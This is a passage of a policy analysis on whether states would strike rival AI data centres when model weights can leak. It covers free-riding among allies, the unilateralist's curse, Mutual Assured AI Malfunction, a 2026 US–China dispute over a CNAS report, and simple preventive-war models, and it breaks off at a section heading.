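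Some people may pay because they want to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), every member of a group but one received a $10 bonus, and anyone who received it could give up a few dollars to help the one who didn't. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, even though somebody else might have paid if they had waited. The share was highest when helping cost only $1 and the experimenters named the donors in front of everyone. A larger group is more likely to include at least one person who wants to be the one who acts.

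Some political leaders may also want credit for acting first. But people's willingness to give up a dollar to help a stranger is poor evidence of whether leaders would start a war, and a government answers to people who would share the war's burdens but might not share the credit.

### Could allies share the cost?

A strike that no state would carry out alone may still be worthwhile for several together. Suppose there are three holders, and three other states are considering a strike on one of them. The strike would bring those three states a total benefit of 30 and cost 15, so if each paid 5, each would have a net gain of 5. Ten states sharing the cost equally could justify a strike when there are as many as five holders, but a state acting alone could justify one only when there are no more than two.

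Sharing the cost also makes states less inclined to wait. Suppose two states face two holders, so each state gains 20 from a strike. If each state that strikes pays the full cost of 15, the chance that neither strikes is 0.56. If they split that cost when both strike, the chance falls to 0.36.

States can share the cost of missiles, but acting together may not reduce the retaliation each of them faces. A target with enough weapons could hit every member of the coalition as hard as it would have hit a lone attacker. It could also concentrate on the member that did most, in which case each ally would want its own role to look minor. Britain's experience after the raid on Libya suggests that even lending bases may attract retaliation.

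Allies could instead pay one state to strike. With three holders, the striker loses 5 on balance and two other states gain 10 each, so they could cover its loss by paying 2.5 each. But each would prefer the other to pay, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Neither has a reason to pay once the strike is over, and if they pay in advance, the striker can keep the money and do nothing. Allies who deal with each other every year can punish a broken promise more easily than strangers can.

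Das and Roy Chowdhury (2008), in *Deterrence, Preemption and Panic*, model several countries with a common terrorist enemy. In most cases, cooperation leads the countries to attack the terrorists more and spend less on defence. But the model also has an equilibrium in which every country does its share without an agreement, because if any country did slightly less, the terrorists would launch a far larger campaign and cause panic.

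Allies might not be able to free-ride if each supplied something essential to the strike, such as bases, permission to fly over its territory, or intelligence about the target, because the strike would fail if any of them refused. But each ally would then also have a veto, and a government that expected another to refuse would have no reason to join.

### The opposite danger

Free-riding leads to too few strikes when each state correctly judges that a strike would help. When states can misjudge, having more of them can lead to a strike that almost all of them think is a mistake. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act for everybody, the member most optimistic about acting decides, and that member is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

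Suppose a strike would do more harm than good, and each of five states has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one favours the strike is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, and one state is enough to carry it out. With ten states the chance would be 65%.

The error need not be large. A government that overlooked one of three holders would expect a net gain of 5 from a strike that would really bring it a net loss of 5. This mistake is easy to make when nobody knows who has copied a model. Allies that share intelligence may all overlook the same holder, so their errors may not be independent. If the allies were always right or wrong together, the chance of a mistaken strike would be only 10%, no matter how many allies there were.

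A vote would help much more. If the five states struck only when at least three of them favoured striking, the chance of a mistaken strike would fall from 41% to under 1%. But a vote binds only states that agree to obey it, and after a correct vote in favour, somebody still has to carry out the strike.

A mistaken strike doesn't always harm the other states. If there are three holders and the striker bears the whole cost, the striker loses 5 but each of the other four states gains 10, because the mistake led it to act when free-riding would otherwise have prevented a strike. If the strike also costs each of the others 20, perhaps because the war spreads or cuts off their supply of chips, each of them loses 10 and the five states together lose 45. Free-riding is therefore the larger problem when many states benefit and the striker alone bears the cost, while the curse is the larger problem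 when much of the cost falls on others, as it probably would in a war between nuclear powers.

The risk of a mistaken strike also depends on what states believe about each other. Suppose any of the five states that mistakenly counts two holders assumes that the others have made the same count. It then expects that one of them may strike, so in the mixed equilibrium it would strike only 7% of the time. The chance of a mistaken strike falls from 41% to about 3%. But a government that thinks it alone has understood the danger expects no other state to act, so it will strike. The curse is therefore most dangerous among states that don't trust each other's judgement.

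Secrecy increases the risk of a strike. A government planning covert sabotage can't ask many others to check its reasoning, and it may escape retaliation if the target never learns who did it. Suppose secrecy cut the striker's losses from 15 to 5 without making the strike less effective. With three holders and three would-be strikers, the chance that nobody strikes would fall from 1 to 0.35.

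## Can a strike still work by destroying computing power?

A group that copies a model's weights but has few chips can run only a few copies of the model and can't train a better one. A government could therefore still want to bomb a rival's data centres even if it knows the rival's model has leaked. Other people's copies would survive the strike, but most of those people can do little with them.

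### Counting only the holders with enough compute

Suppose ten actors hold the weights and two of them have enough compute to threaten the striker. If the other eight can do no harm, N is effectively 2. With the numbers used earlier, the striker gains 20 and loses 15 by striking one of the two, so the strike is worthwhile. If all ten were equally dangerous, the striker would gain less than 0.1 from the same strike.

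N could be smaller still for a state with plenty of compute, since a striker doesn't count itself as a threat. If the United States and China were the only countries with enough compute, each would face one dangerous rival, and striking that rival would gain 40.

A strike on computing power could plausibly still work because compute is scarce. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that China is level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but that the G7 group dominates semiconductors and cloud computing. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard benchmarks, and note that few companies can make the chips. Developers also need vast compute to deploy advanced models, according to CNAS (2025).

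Another argument for striking compute is that nobody can copy a model before it exists. If the target needs its data centres to train its next model, destroying them could prevent that training, and the model that has already leaked would gradually become outdated.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the other eight holders can do no harm. If each has even a 3.5% chance of causing the loss, the gain from striking one of the two strong holders falls from 20 to 15, and the strike only breaks even. With a thousand small holders, a chance of about one in 3,500 each has the same effect. A government can reasonably put these chances near zero if it fears domination by another state, because a few chips aren't enough to subdue a great power, but not if it fears a cyberattack or an engineered disease.

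The cost of running advanced AI models could reduce the number of small actors that pose a danger. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) finds that the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly need substantial compute to run, not only to train. But it expects this requirement to hurt defenders more than attackers in cyberspace, because a defender may be unable to afford the best AI for everything it has to protect, while an attacker can spend a modest budget on one part.

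### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on the vulnerability of large AI projects. They argue that if one state were about to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) alone, its rivals would fear for their survival whether or not that state kept control of it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project. Since every state can foresee this, none should make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

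Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of measures, from the least to the most severe:

- espionage
- covert sabotage
- overt cyberattacks
- physical attacks on data centres
- broader hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" says physical attacks are probably unnecessary. To keep a small incident from growing into a war, it recommends that states make clear to one another how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that would distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

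"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the AI superpowers, with no treaty required. A state can expect to lose its AI project if any one rival finds the risk unacceptable. This makes the threat of sabotage more credible, but it also creates the conditions for the unilateralist's curse, because the most alarmed government decides for all of them.

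*Superintelligence Strategy* addresses copied models through a separate policy of nonproliferation. It argues that deterrence works by influencing what superpowers intend, but terrorists and small rogue states are less predictable, so governments have to limit what they can do. The policy has three parts. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers. Information security means protecting weights and research ideas. AI security means building safeguards into models and checking who uses them.

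The paper argues that defences strong enough to keep secrets from a superpower are implausible, and that trying to build them would be self-defeating, partly because many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese citizens. It treats the public release of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction as a greater concern, because nobody could reverse it. It proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist.

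MAIM is therefore a plan for stopping a few very large projects before they finish, and it offers no way to recover a finished model. It also depends on the policy toward all other actors. *Superintelligence Strategy* concedes that a clear escalation ladder has little deterrent value if rogue regimes or extremists acquire large stocks of chips.

### The dispute over *Superpowers and AGI*

In August 2026 Americans and Chinese quarrelled publicly over the idea of striking data centres, which had previously been discussed only in theory. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect US-Chinese competition. Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable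 cost.

The report's summary lists nine recommendations and doesn't mention military strikes. One recommendation is to simulate when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. Others are to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, to deny China American resources and technology, and to open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China.

It does recommend preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This is a serious alternative to a strike for a country with most of the world's compute, because a stolen copy would remove China's lead in software and the United States could then run the model at a much larger scale than China could. Theft would not help if the fear is that China will lose control of its system.

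Press accounts attribute stronger language to the report. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI, and that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". It also quotes a judgement that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

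Stokes went further at an online event about a week after publication. According to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese article on the dispute, Stokes said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. The measures under discussion ranged from diplomacy and espionage to physical attacks on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. Stokes acknowledged such attacks could lead to full-scale war.

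William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to risk war between two nuclear powers over what a data centre might be used for. The Chinese news site Guancha used almost the same words. Its article *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) objects that a technology nobody has yet built has become a reason to attack civilian infrastructure, which pushes technological competition towards a shooting war. The headline overstates the case by claiming that the think tank proposed an attack, since Stokes wanted the government to prepare for a decision, not to bomb anything now.

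Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. 愛傳媒 reports that Hu wants China to threaten American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States, and to keep strengthening its nuclear forces. Hu says the purpose is to prevent a war by making its consequences clear. These are a commentator's views, not government policy, but they show how quickly a discussion about data centres can widen to other targets. If the two countries started destroying each other's data centres, the United States would have about seven times as much compute to lose as China.

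The quarrel was also awkward for diplomacy because the two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, planned for mid-September.

### Compute that a strike would miss

Both countries keep most of their compute at home, which Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* expects to protect it from all but the most aggressive attacks. It also warns that much of a large economy could come to depend on a few dozen very large sites. That concentration would help an attacker, but the global spread of AI resources would not. Mark Beall's talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* points out that dozens of facilities around the world already have the compute, electricity and expertise that AGI needs, and that these resources are growing every day.

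A developer can also use machines in other countries. Suppose a target has 100 units of compute, 70 at home and 30 rented abroad. A strike that destroys 80% of the domestic machines leaves it with 44 units. A training run that would have taken 8 months on all its machines now takes about 18, a delay of about 10 months. If the target can rent another 20 units abroad, the run takes 12.5 months, and the delay shrinks to 4.5.

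To close this gap, the striker would have to attack countries that had done it no harm, or persuade them to cut off the target's access. Saudi Arabia and Oman are among the countries committed to enormous new data centres, according to the Modern War Institute. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may see such sites as a way to harm a rival. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

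Some of the computers a rival rents may belong to companies in the attacking country. Anthropic describes a scenario in which Chinese companies match or overtake the best American AI by exploiting loopholes that give them access to American compute. Anthropic competes with those companies and would gain from tighter rules. But if Anthropic is right about the loopholes, Washington could take away part of China's compute by changing a regulation, which would be far cheaper and safer than bombing.

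### How quickly could the target recover?

Builders can usually put up the shell of a very large data centre in 18 to 24 months, according to PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026). Electricity is increasingly the main constraint, because new sites wait a long time for a grid connection. This might hold China back less than others, since Goujon and colleagues rate it ahead in energy. A target could also move surviving chips into ordinary data centres, and companies are already converting some of these for AI.

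Setting the leader back two years would be valuable if nobody else could take its place. A follower that has weights but no compute may take longer to do so than its lag in months suggests. Scarce compute can therefore lengthen the time that a strike gains.

Replacing the chips could be quicker than replacing the buildings. The world's stock of AI compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If a target lost every chip but kept receiving new ones at that pace, it would recover its old total in nine months, and after two years it would have 84% of what it would have had without the strike. A strike therefore needs a lasting embargo to go with it, although wartime supply would almost certainly be worse, especially for China, which is already short of chips.

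An embargo strong enough to keep the target from recovering after a strike would weaken it substantially even without the strike, since a year without new chips would cut its share of the world's compute by more than half. Smuggling and domestic production weaken real embargoes, but they would also help the target rebuild after a strike. Bombing therefore adds less than a comparison with doing nothing suggests.

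As the cost of running AI models falls, a target can do more with the computing power that survives a strike. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls 13-fold each year. At that rate, a target left with 44% of its compute could run an equally able model on the same scale as before in just under four months. Recovery would take eleven months if the strike destroyed 90% of its compute, and about 21 months if it destroyed 99%. Some of the fall in cost probably comes from newer chips, and the delays would be longer if the target couldn't get them.

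These delays apply to a fixed level of ability. The target's rivals would also benefit from falling costs, and they would still have all their machines. A strike could therefore keep the target behind its rivals for years but delay any particular dangerous use by only a few months. That would suit a government that wants to preserve its lead, but it would do little for one that fears what the target can already do.

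Running a model also takes fewer resources than training one. *Data Center Warfare* estimates that the machines serving a finished model to users need about half the power of a training facility, but that figure is for serving a large number of customers. An actor that needs only one copy of a large open model can run it on a few dozen chips, which no bombing campaign against large data centres would reach.

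### How many targets, and when to strike?

Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, thinks the threat behind MAIM isn't credible. His first practical objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is that, without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory.

Whether the number of sites is decisive depends on how complete the destruction has to be. Suppose each attack on a site has a 95% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of destroying every site is 21% if there are 30 of them, and about one in five million if there are 300. But in both cases the attacker destroys 95% of the sites on average. If the aim is only to slow the target down, partial success may be enough, although attacking 300 sites still takes far more weapons than attacking 30 and looks much more like a general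 war.

Mazarr also objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, and superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, and a misreading could start a war. Waiting too long is also dangerous, because a state that had already reached superintelligence might be able to block an attack. The CNAS report similarly warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a distinct event nor observable.

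Mazarr also argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, when peace depended on both sides being able to retaliate after a first strike. MAIM would make first strikes routine. Mazarr proposes a policy of restraint and resilience, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and protect their societies against attacks that use AI. The policy would include dispersing and concealing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want the opposite, because they think deterrence works only while large projects remain vulnerable.

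*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects the arguments on both sides. Delaney answers the objection that the threshold for a strike is undefined by arguing that ambiguity can also deter. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if it knew nobody would ever shoot. States can also reveal their limits by escalating gradually, beginning with cyberattacks and leaving time to negotiate.

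Delaney argues that compute is still highly centralised, which limits the number of targets, and that it is relatively easy to destroy. A state could protect its compute by building underground or spreading training across many sites, but this would take time and money and might let its rival catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as normal construction.

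Delaney then estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with China as the attacker and the United States as the leader. The first estimate is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Given that, there is a 60% chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and given both, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. The result would be 39% if each estimate were ten points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower.

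A leak would affect the 70% figure first, because that figure depends on no other country having similar capabilities. Delaney notes that a state that can keep stealing its rival's weights may never fall far enough behind to need an attack. But even with identical models, China might have too little computing power to compete.

When compute is scarce, copying advanced AI no longer protects the weaker side, which gives it more reason to strike. But China, as the weaker side, would have to cripple the country with most of the world's compute, a much larger task than the United States would face in attacking China. The United States would also have less reason to strike, because China would be less able to use what it copies.

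### What a nuclear-armed target could still do

A strike on data centres does not destroy the target's nuclear weapons. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to change the basic fact of the nuclear age, that a state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the US population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

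Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that cares enough about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent, and a government that had just lost the technology it had staked its future on would care a great deal.

To escape this, a state with advanced AI would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts it could do either. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test, and the rival could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements or new ways to deliver its weapons. Partial success might be enough against data centres, but against nuclear weapons it would be a disaster, because a few surviving warheads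 can destroy several cities.

Fearon's argument weakens the case for a strike in two ways. The target can retaliate, which makes a strike riskier for the attacker, and the first state to get AGI would gain less than its rivals fear, so a strike would prevent a smaller loss. Even an enormous economic lead would not allow that state to conquer a nuclear power. It would also need time to design factories, produce new weapons and train people to use them.

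In the N-holder model, halving the loss from 100 to 50 halves the gain from a strike. Against a lone rival, the gain falls from 40 to 20, only 5 more than the strike's cost. If the striker would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war, a one-in-2,000 chance of starting one removes that margin. With two dangerous holders, the gain falls to 10, so the strike is not worthwhile even without nuclear risk.

Not everyone accepts that the loss is so limited. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which alone had superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. No promise made beforehand could then restrain that country, so a rival might have a rational case for war. One reader replied that the figure was below 10%, because new weapons would not reliably stop nuclear retaliation. Fearon finds it hard to reason about superintelligence at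 all, since nobody can define what it could do. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable.

Rendall and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a strike could eliminate a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. But if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, they think leaders might take the risk, as President Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders would have to believe Fearon's reasoning for it to restrain them.

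Fearon also warns against assuming that AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work, including the government's own, by force if necessary. The assumption would not justify a strike on only one rival, since any remaining project would be just as dangerous.

Fearon is more concerned that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or even radiological weapons. A count of AI holders based on large amounts of compute leaves these actors out. Fearon suggests that the United States and China have a common interest in restraining them, much as Washington and Moscow once cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, although AI's many peaceful uses would make the task harder. Neither country is likely to cooperate with a government that has just bombed its data centres.

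## Does the prospect of a leak bring a strike forward?

A government that expects a rival's AI to leak might strike sooner, while only the rival has it, or hold back because a strike will soon achieve little. Striking sooner makes sense only if it would stop the leak. If copies will spread anyway, the government does better to wait, and it may later find that a strike is no longer worthwhile.

### War while a weapon is spreading

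*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) treats the coming power shift as a matter of chance, whereas most models of preventive war treat it as certain. One state has a new weapon, and in every period its rival may get it too, through research, trade or spying. The first state can attack before that happens, and the winner of a war takes everything in dispute from then on.

Their condition for war uses the discount factor, δ, and these quantities:

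- g is the chance, each period, that the rival gets the weapon.
- p is the monopolist's chance of winning a war now, and Δ is how far that chance falls once both states have the weapon.
- k is what a war costs the monopolist in every period from then on, and K is what it costs both states together.

The monopolist attacks if

[δ/(1 − δ)] × g × (Δ − K) > (1 − p) + k.

The table uses p = 0.9, δ = 0.9, k = 0.05 and K = 0.1.

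| Fall in chance of winning (Δ) | Chance per period (g) above which the monopolist attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 or less | never attacks |

In the model, a state that alone has the weapon may attack if it expects its rival to get it soon. It keeps the peace if it thinks the rival is far from success, even when it has a great deal to lose. Once both states have the weapon, war never occurs, because no further shift in power is coming.

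Bas and Coe apply the model to the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. Māori tribes on the northern coast got muskets from European ships and expected the tribes to the south to get them soon. They couldn't stop the ships, so they attacked the southern tribes first. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe infer this preventive motive from the tribes' situation, and muskets also made raiding easy enough to attract tribes that had nothing to fear. Still, the case suggests that a leading AI state that could not stop a leak might attack the rival best able to use the copies.

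War can also come before either state has the weapon, if one is much more likely to get it. Suppose one state has a 10% chance of getting it next period and the other has a 30% chance. If being the only state with the weapon raises the chance of victory by 30 percentage points, and nothing changes when both have it, the first state's chance of winning falls by 6 points on average. If both had a 30% chance of getting the weapon, the expected change would be zero. Rivals that copy each other quickly should have similar chances of getting it, which weakens this motive for war. Uncertainty weakens it too. Most new technologies barely change the military balance, so a government that can't tell what is coming will expect a small change.

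Bas and Coe think the Six-Day War of 1967, the textbook case of pre-emption, may partly fit this pattern. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes, and Israel may have feared a strike on its reactor at Dimona. They acknowledge that historians dispute this account.

### Waiting for the last moment

A rival's chance of success usually grows as its programme advances. Bas and Coe find that when this happens, the monopolist's reason to attack also grows, so the monopolist puts off war until the rival seems close to success. Waiting avoids fighting in the meantime, but the rival may succeed before the monopolist attacks.

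Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb by 1953 and thought 1951 or 1952 unlikely, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Some historians argue instead that a war would have been too expensive for a country that had demobilised, or that Americans would have found it immoral. Bas and Coe reply that Washington took only two years to rearm once it decided to, so it could have prepared earlier if it had felt any urgency. They concede that they can't tell from their model which explanation is right.

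A rival gains from hiding its progress, even when everyone knows it has a programme. A monopolist that could see every step would attack just before the last one. If it sees nothing, it has to guess how close the rival is, and no single moment looks urgent enough for war.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a rival that chooses whether to start a programme and another state that observes the programme imperfectly. The observer again waits until success seems imminent. Some rivals succeed sooner than it expects, and it sometimes attacks one that was not close to success. Better monitoring can encourage proliferation, presumably because a well-informed observer can more safely leave a new programme alone.

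The timing of nonproliferation agreements follows a similar pattern. In separate work, Bas and Coe find that states make them either early in a programme or near its end, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and continue its programme. With AI, a state that waits for a late deal takes a risk, because it will have much less to bargain with if its model leaks first.

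### When a rival might be building in secret

In their 2014 article *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro study a government that can't be sure whether its rival has a weapons programme, so its threat to attack may not deter the rival from starting one. War becomes possible under three conditions: the rival can build the weapon in secret, the finished weapon would be worth more to the rival than the programme costs, and the shift in power would hurt the government more than a preventive war would. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

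A simple game of this kind shows why many such attacks would be mistakes. Suppose a finished weapon is worth 50 to the rival, and building it uses up 30. The government loses 100 if the rival finishes. It loses 15 whenever it strikes, and a strike works 80% of the time. A strike hurts the rival equally whether or not the rival is building a weapon.

In equilibrium each side is unpredictable. If the rival always built, the government would always strike and the rival would do better not to build, but if it never built, the government would never strike and the rival would do better to build. The rival builds with probability 15/80, or about 19%, and the government strikes half the time. About 81% of the strikes hit a rival that was building nothing. If a strike cost only 5, that share would be 94%, because the government would strike on weaker suspicions. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude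 that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to fight it against a rival that is not arming.

AI fits this pattern well because a dangerous training run can look like an ordinary commercial one, and a state that steals a finished model doesn't need a training programme that others could detect.

### To preserve a monopoly or to prevent one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, draw on this literature to ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause a preventive war. They consider four variables:

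- the expected shift in power, including its size, speed and duration
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

They consider three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to an attack. They conclude, also in RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that war is unlikely in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

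Bas and Coe's model suggests why a state that already has AGI might be more willing to strike than one trying to stop somebody else's AGI. The first knows what its AGI can do and would fight with its help, while the second would be fighting a stronger opponent over something that might not work. This comparison is a judgement based on scenarios, since no state has ever had a monopoly on AGI.

If Burdette and Demelash are right, the most dangerous period begins when one state gets AGI and ends when others have it. Leaks shorten that period but also make it more tense, because the monopolist knows it has little time. But open models trail public closed ones by about three to eight months, so a monopolist that spent a year preparing for war might have no monopoly left to defend. A monopoly based on computing power would last longer.

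Leaders' beliefs about AI affect the risk of a preventive strike as much as the technology does. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes RAND's finding that the risk is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever is first. Clark sees a dilemma, because explaining to policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, leaders may feel they have time to catch up.

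Whether the weaker side attacks to prevent a monopoly also depends on what it expects. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state racing towards superintelligence as a decisive weapon invites attack unless its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. They consider secrecy unlikely at the scale required. A rival that expects to copy the leader's models has more reason to think it can stay in the race. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they may not expect a monopoly.

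### Strike now or wait?

The N-holder model can show how a possible leak changes the timing of a strike. The values are again q = 0.5, L = 100, e = 0.8 and c = 15. One rival holds the capability, and the government can strike now or wait. If it waits, it learns whether the rival will become a threat, but two more holders may appear in the meantime, with probability λ.

If the government strikes now, it loses 15 from the strike itself and still has a 10% chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 25. If it waits and nothing leaks, it strikes only if the rival proves dangerous. Half the time it does strike, losing 15 and keeping a 20% chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 35. Otherwise it loses nothing, so the average is 17.5. Without a leak, waiting therefore lowers the expected loss by 7.5, because the government doesn't attack a harmless rival.

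A leak adds 67.5 to the expected loss in either case, because each new holder has an even chance of causing the loss. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 17.5 + 67.5λ. The expected loss from striking now is 25 if the strike also stops the leak, and 25 + 67.5λ if it doesn't.

| Chance of a leak (λ) | Wait | Strike now, leak stopped | Strike now, leak not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 25 | 25 |
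| 0.1 | 24.3 | 25 | 31.8 |
| 0.3 | 37.8 | 25 | 45.3 |
| 0.5 | 51.3 | 25 | 58.8 |
| 1 | 85 | 25 | 92.5 |

An immediate strike is better than waiting only if it stops the leak and λ is above about 0.11. If it doesn't stop the leak, waiting is better by 7.5 however likely the leak is, and once λ passes 0.83, the immediate strike is also worse than never striking.

A strike may prevent only some leaks. If it prevents a fraction s of them, it beats waiting when s × λ is above 0.11. If λ, the chance of a leak, is 30%, the strike would have to prevent at least 37% of leaks. That is plausible for a new model that exists only on its developer's machines, but much less plausible for a method that other laboratories are about to discover themselves.

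The example depends on several assumptions:

- Any holder can cause the same single loss, and each does so independently.
- The government can strike only the original rival, not the new holders.
- A later strike costs as much and works as well as an early one.
- Waiting always reveals whether the rival is dangerous, and the loss never comes while the government waits.

The last assumption favours waiting the most. If waiting had only an even chance of revealing the truth, the threshold for λ would fall from 0.11 to 0.06. If it revealed nothing, any chance of a leak would favour an immediate strike, provided the strike could stop the leak. A government that shares Mazarr's doubts about intelligence on a rival's AI gains little by waiting for more.

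The rival may also become a threat before the government acts, as the Soviet Union did in 1949. If no leak is possible, an immediate strike is better when a dangerous rival has more than a 23% chance of causing the loss while the government waits.

Weak security at American AI developers probably gives China both good intelligence and leaked technology. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely because the developers can't keep its spies out. If so, China can learn a lot by waiting and may be able to copy what it sees.

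### Copies that nobody can count

In this example, the government knows there is only one holder when it decides whether to strike. In practice, a thief may already have a copy. If so, a strike can't prevent that leak, and the government has less reason to hurry.

Let x be the chance that two other holders already exist in secret, and λ the chance of a further leak. An early strike then beats waiting only if λ × (1 − x) is above 0.11. At x = 0.5, λ has to exceed 0.22. If x is above about 0.89, an early strike does not beat waiting even if a further leak is certain.

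A government that compares a strike only with doing nothing would reach a very different answer. The strike gains 40 if there are no hidden copies and 10 if there are two, so its expected gain exceeds the 15 lost by striking as long as x, the probability that copies exist, is below 0.83. Such a government might therefore go to war even when there is a four-in-five chance that copies already exist.

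Better intelligence would help, but proving that no copies exist may be impossible. Patell and Guest point out that ruling out secret, highly capable AI systems could require tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country to find hidden data centres that could train them. Even this tracking would miss a stolen model running on a few dozen chips.

The target may not know about a theft either. If it warns that copies are safely hidden abroad, the striker can't tell whether to believe it, because any threatened state would say the same.

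### Publishing the weights as insurance

A threatened state could prove that copies exist by publishing its weights. In the example, two additional holders reduce the gain from striking a rival of unknown intentions from 40 to 10, which is less than the strike costs. If the striker already knows the rival is dangerous, the gain with two additional holders is still 20, and only a third would bring it below the cost.

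This protection works only if the new holders can seriously threaten the striker. A hundred small groups with a 0.1% chance each would lower the gain only from 40 to 36. Publication also would not protect the target's data centres from a striker concerned mainly with computing power. It would most reassure a rival that feared being left without the technology, because that rival could download it too.

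Publishing the weights has severe drawbacks for the publisher. It gives up its lead and much of its income from selling access, and it can never take the weights back. The new holders may also threaten it. If two of them each had an independent 50% chance of causing the same loss of 100, the publisher's expected loss would be 75. If a foreign attack would also cause a loss of 100, publishing would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of an attack by more than 75 percentage points.

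A government that announces it will publish next month also gives its rival a reason to strike before then. If a leak is certain and a strike can stop it, the rival loses 25 by striking now and 85 by waiting. A state that wanted to use publication as insurance would therefore have to publish before announcing it.

The rival could instead arrange for trusted people abroad to publish the weights only if it is attacked, which would let it keep its lead in peacetime. The striker would then expect to lose 92.5 by attacking, compared with 50 by doing nothing. If the striker knew the rival was dangerous, attacking would still reduce its expected loss slightly, from 100 to 95. But somebody could steal any of the hidden copies, and a false alarm could release the model when no attack had happened. The arrangement would also deter a strike only if the striker knew about it.

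### Can the leader reassure its rivals?

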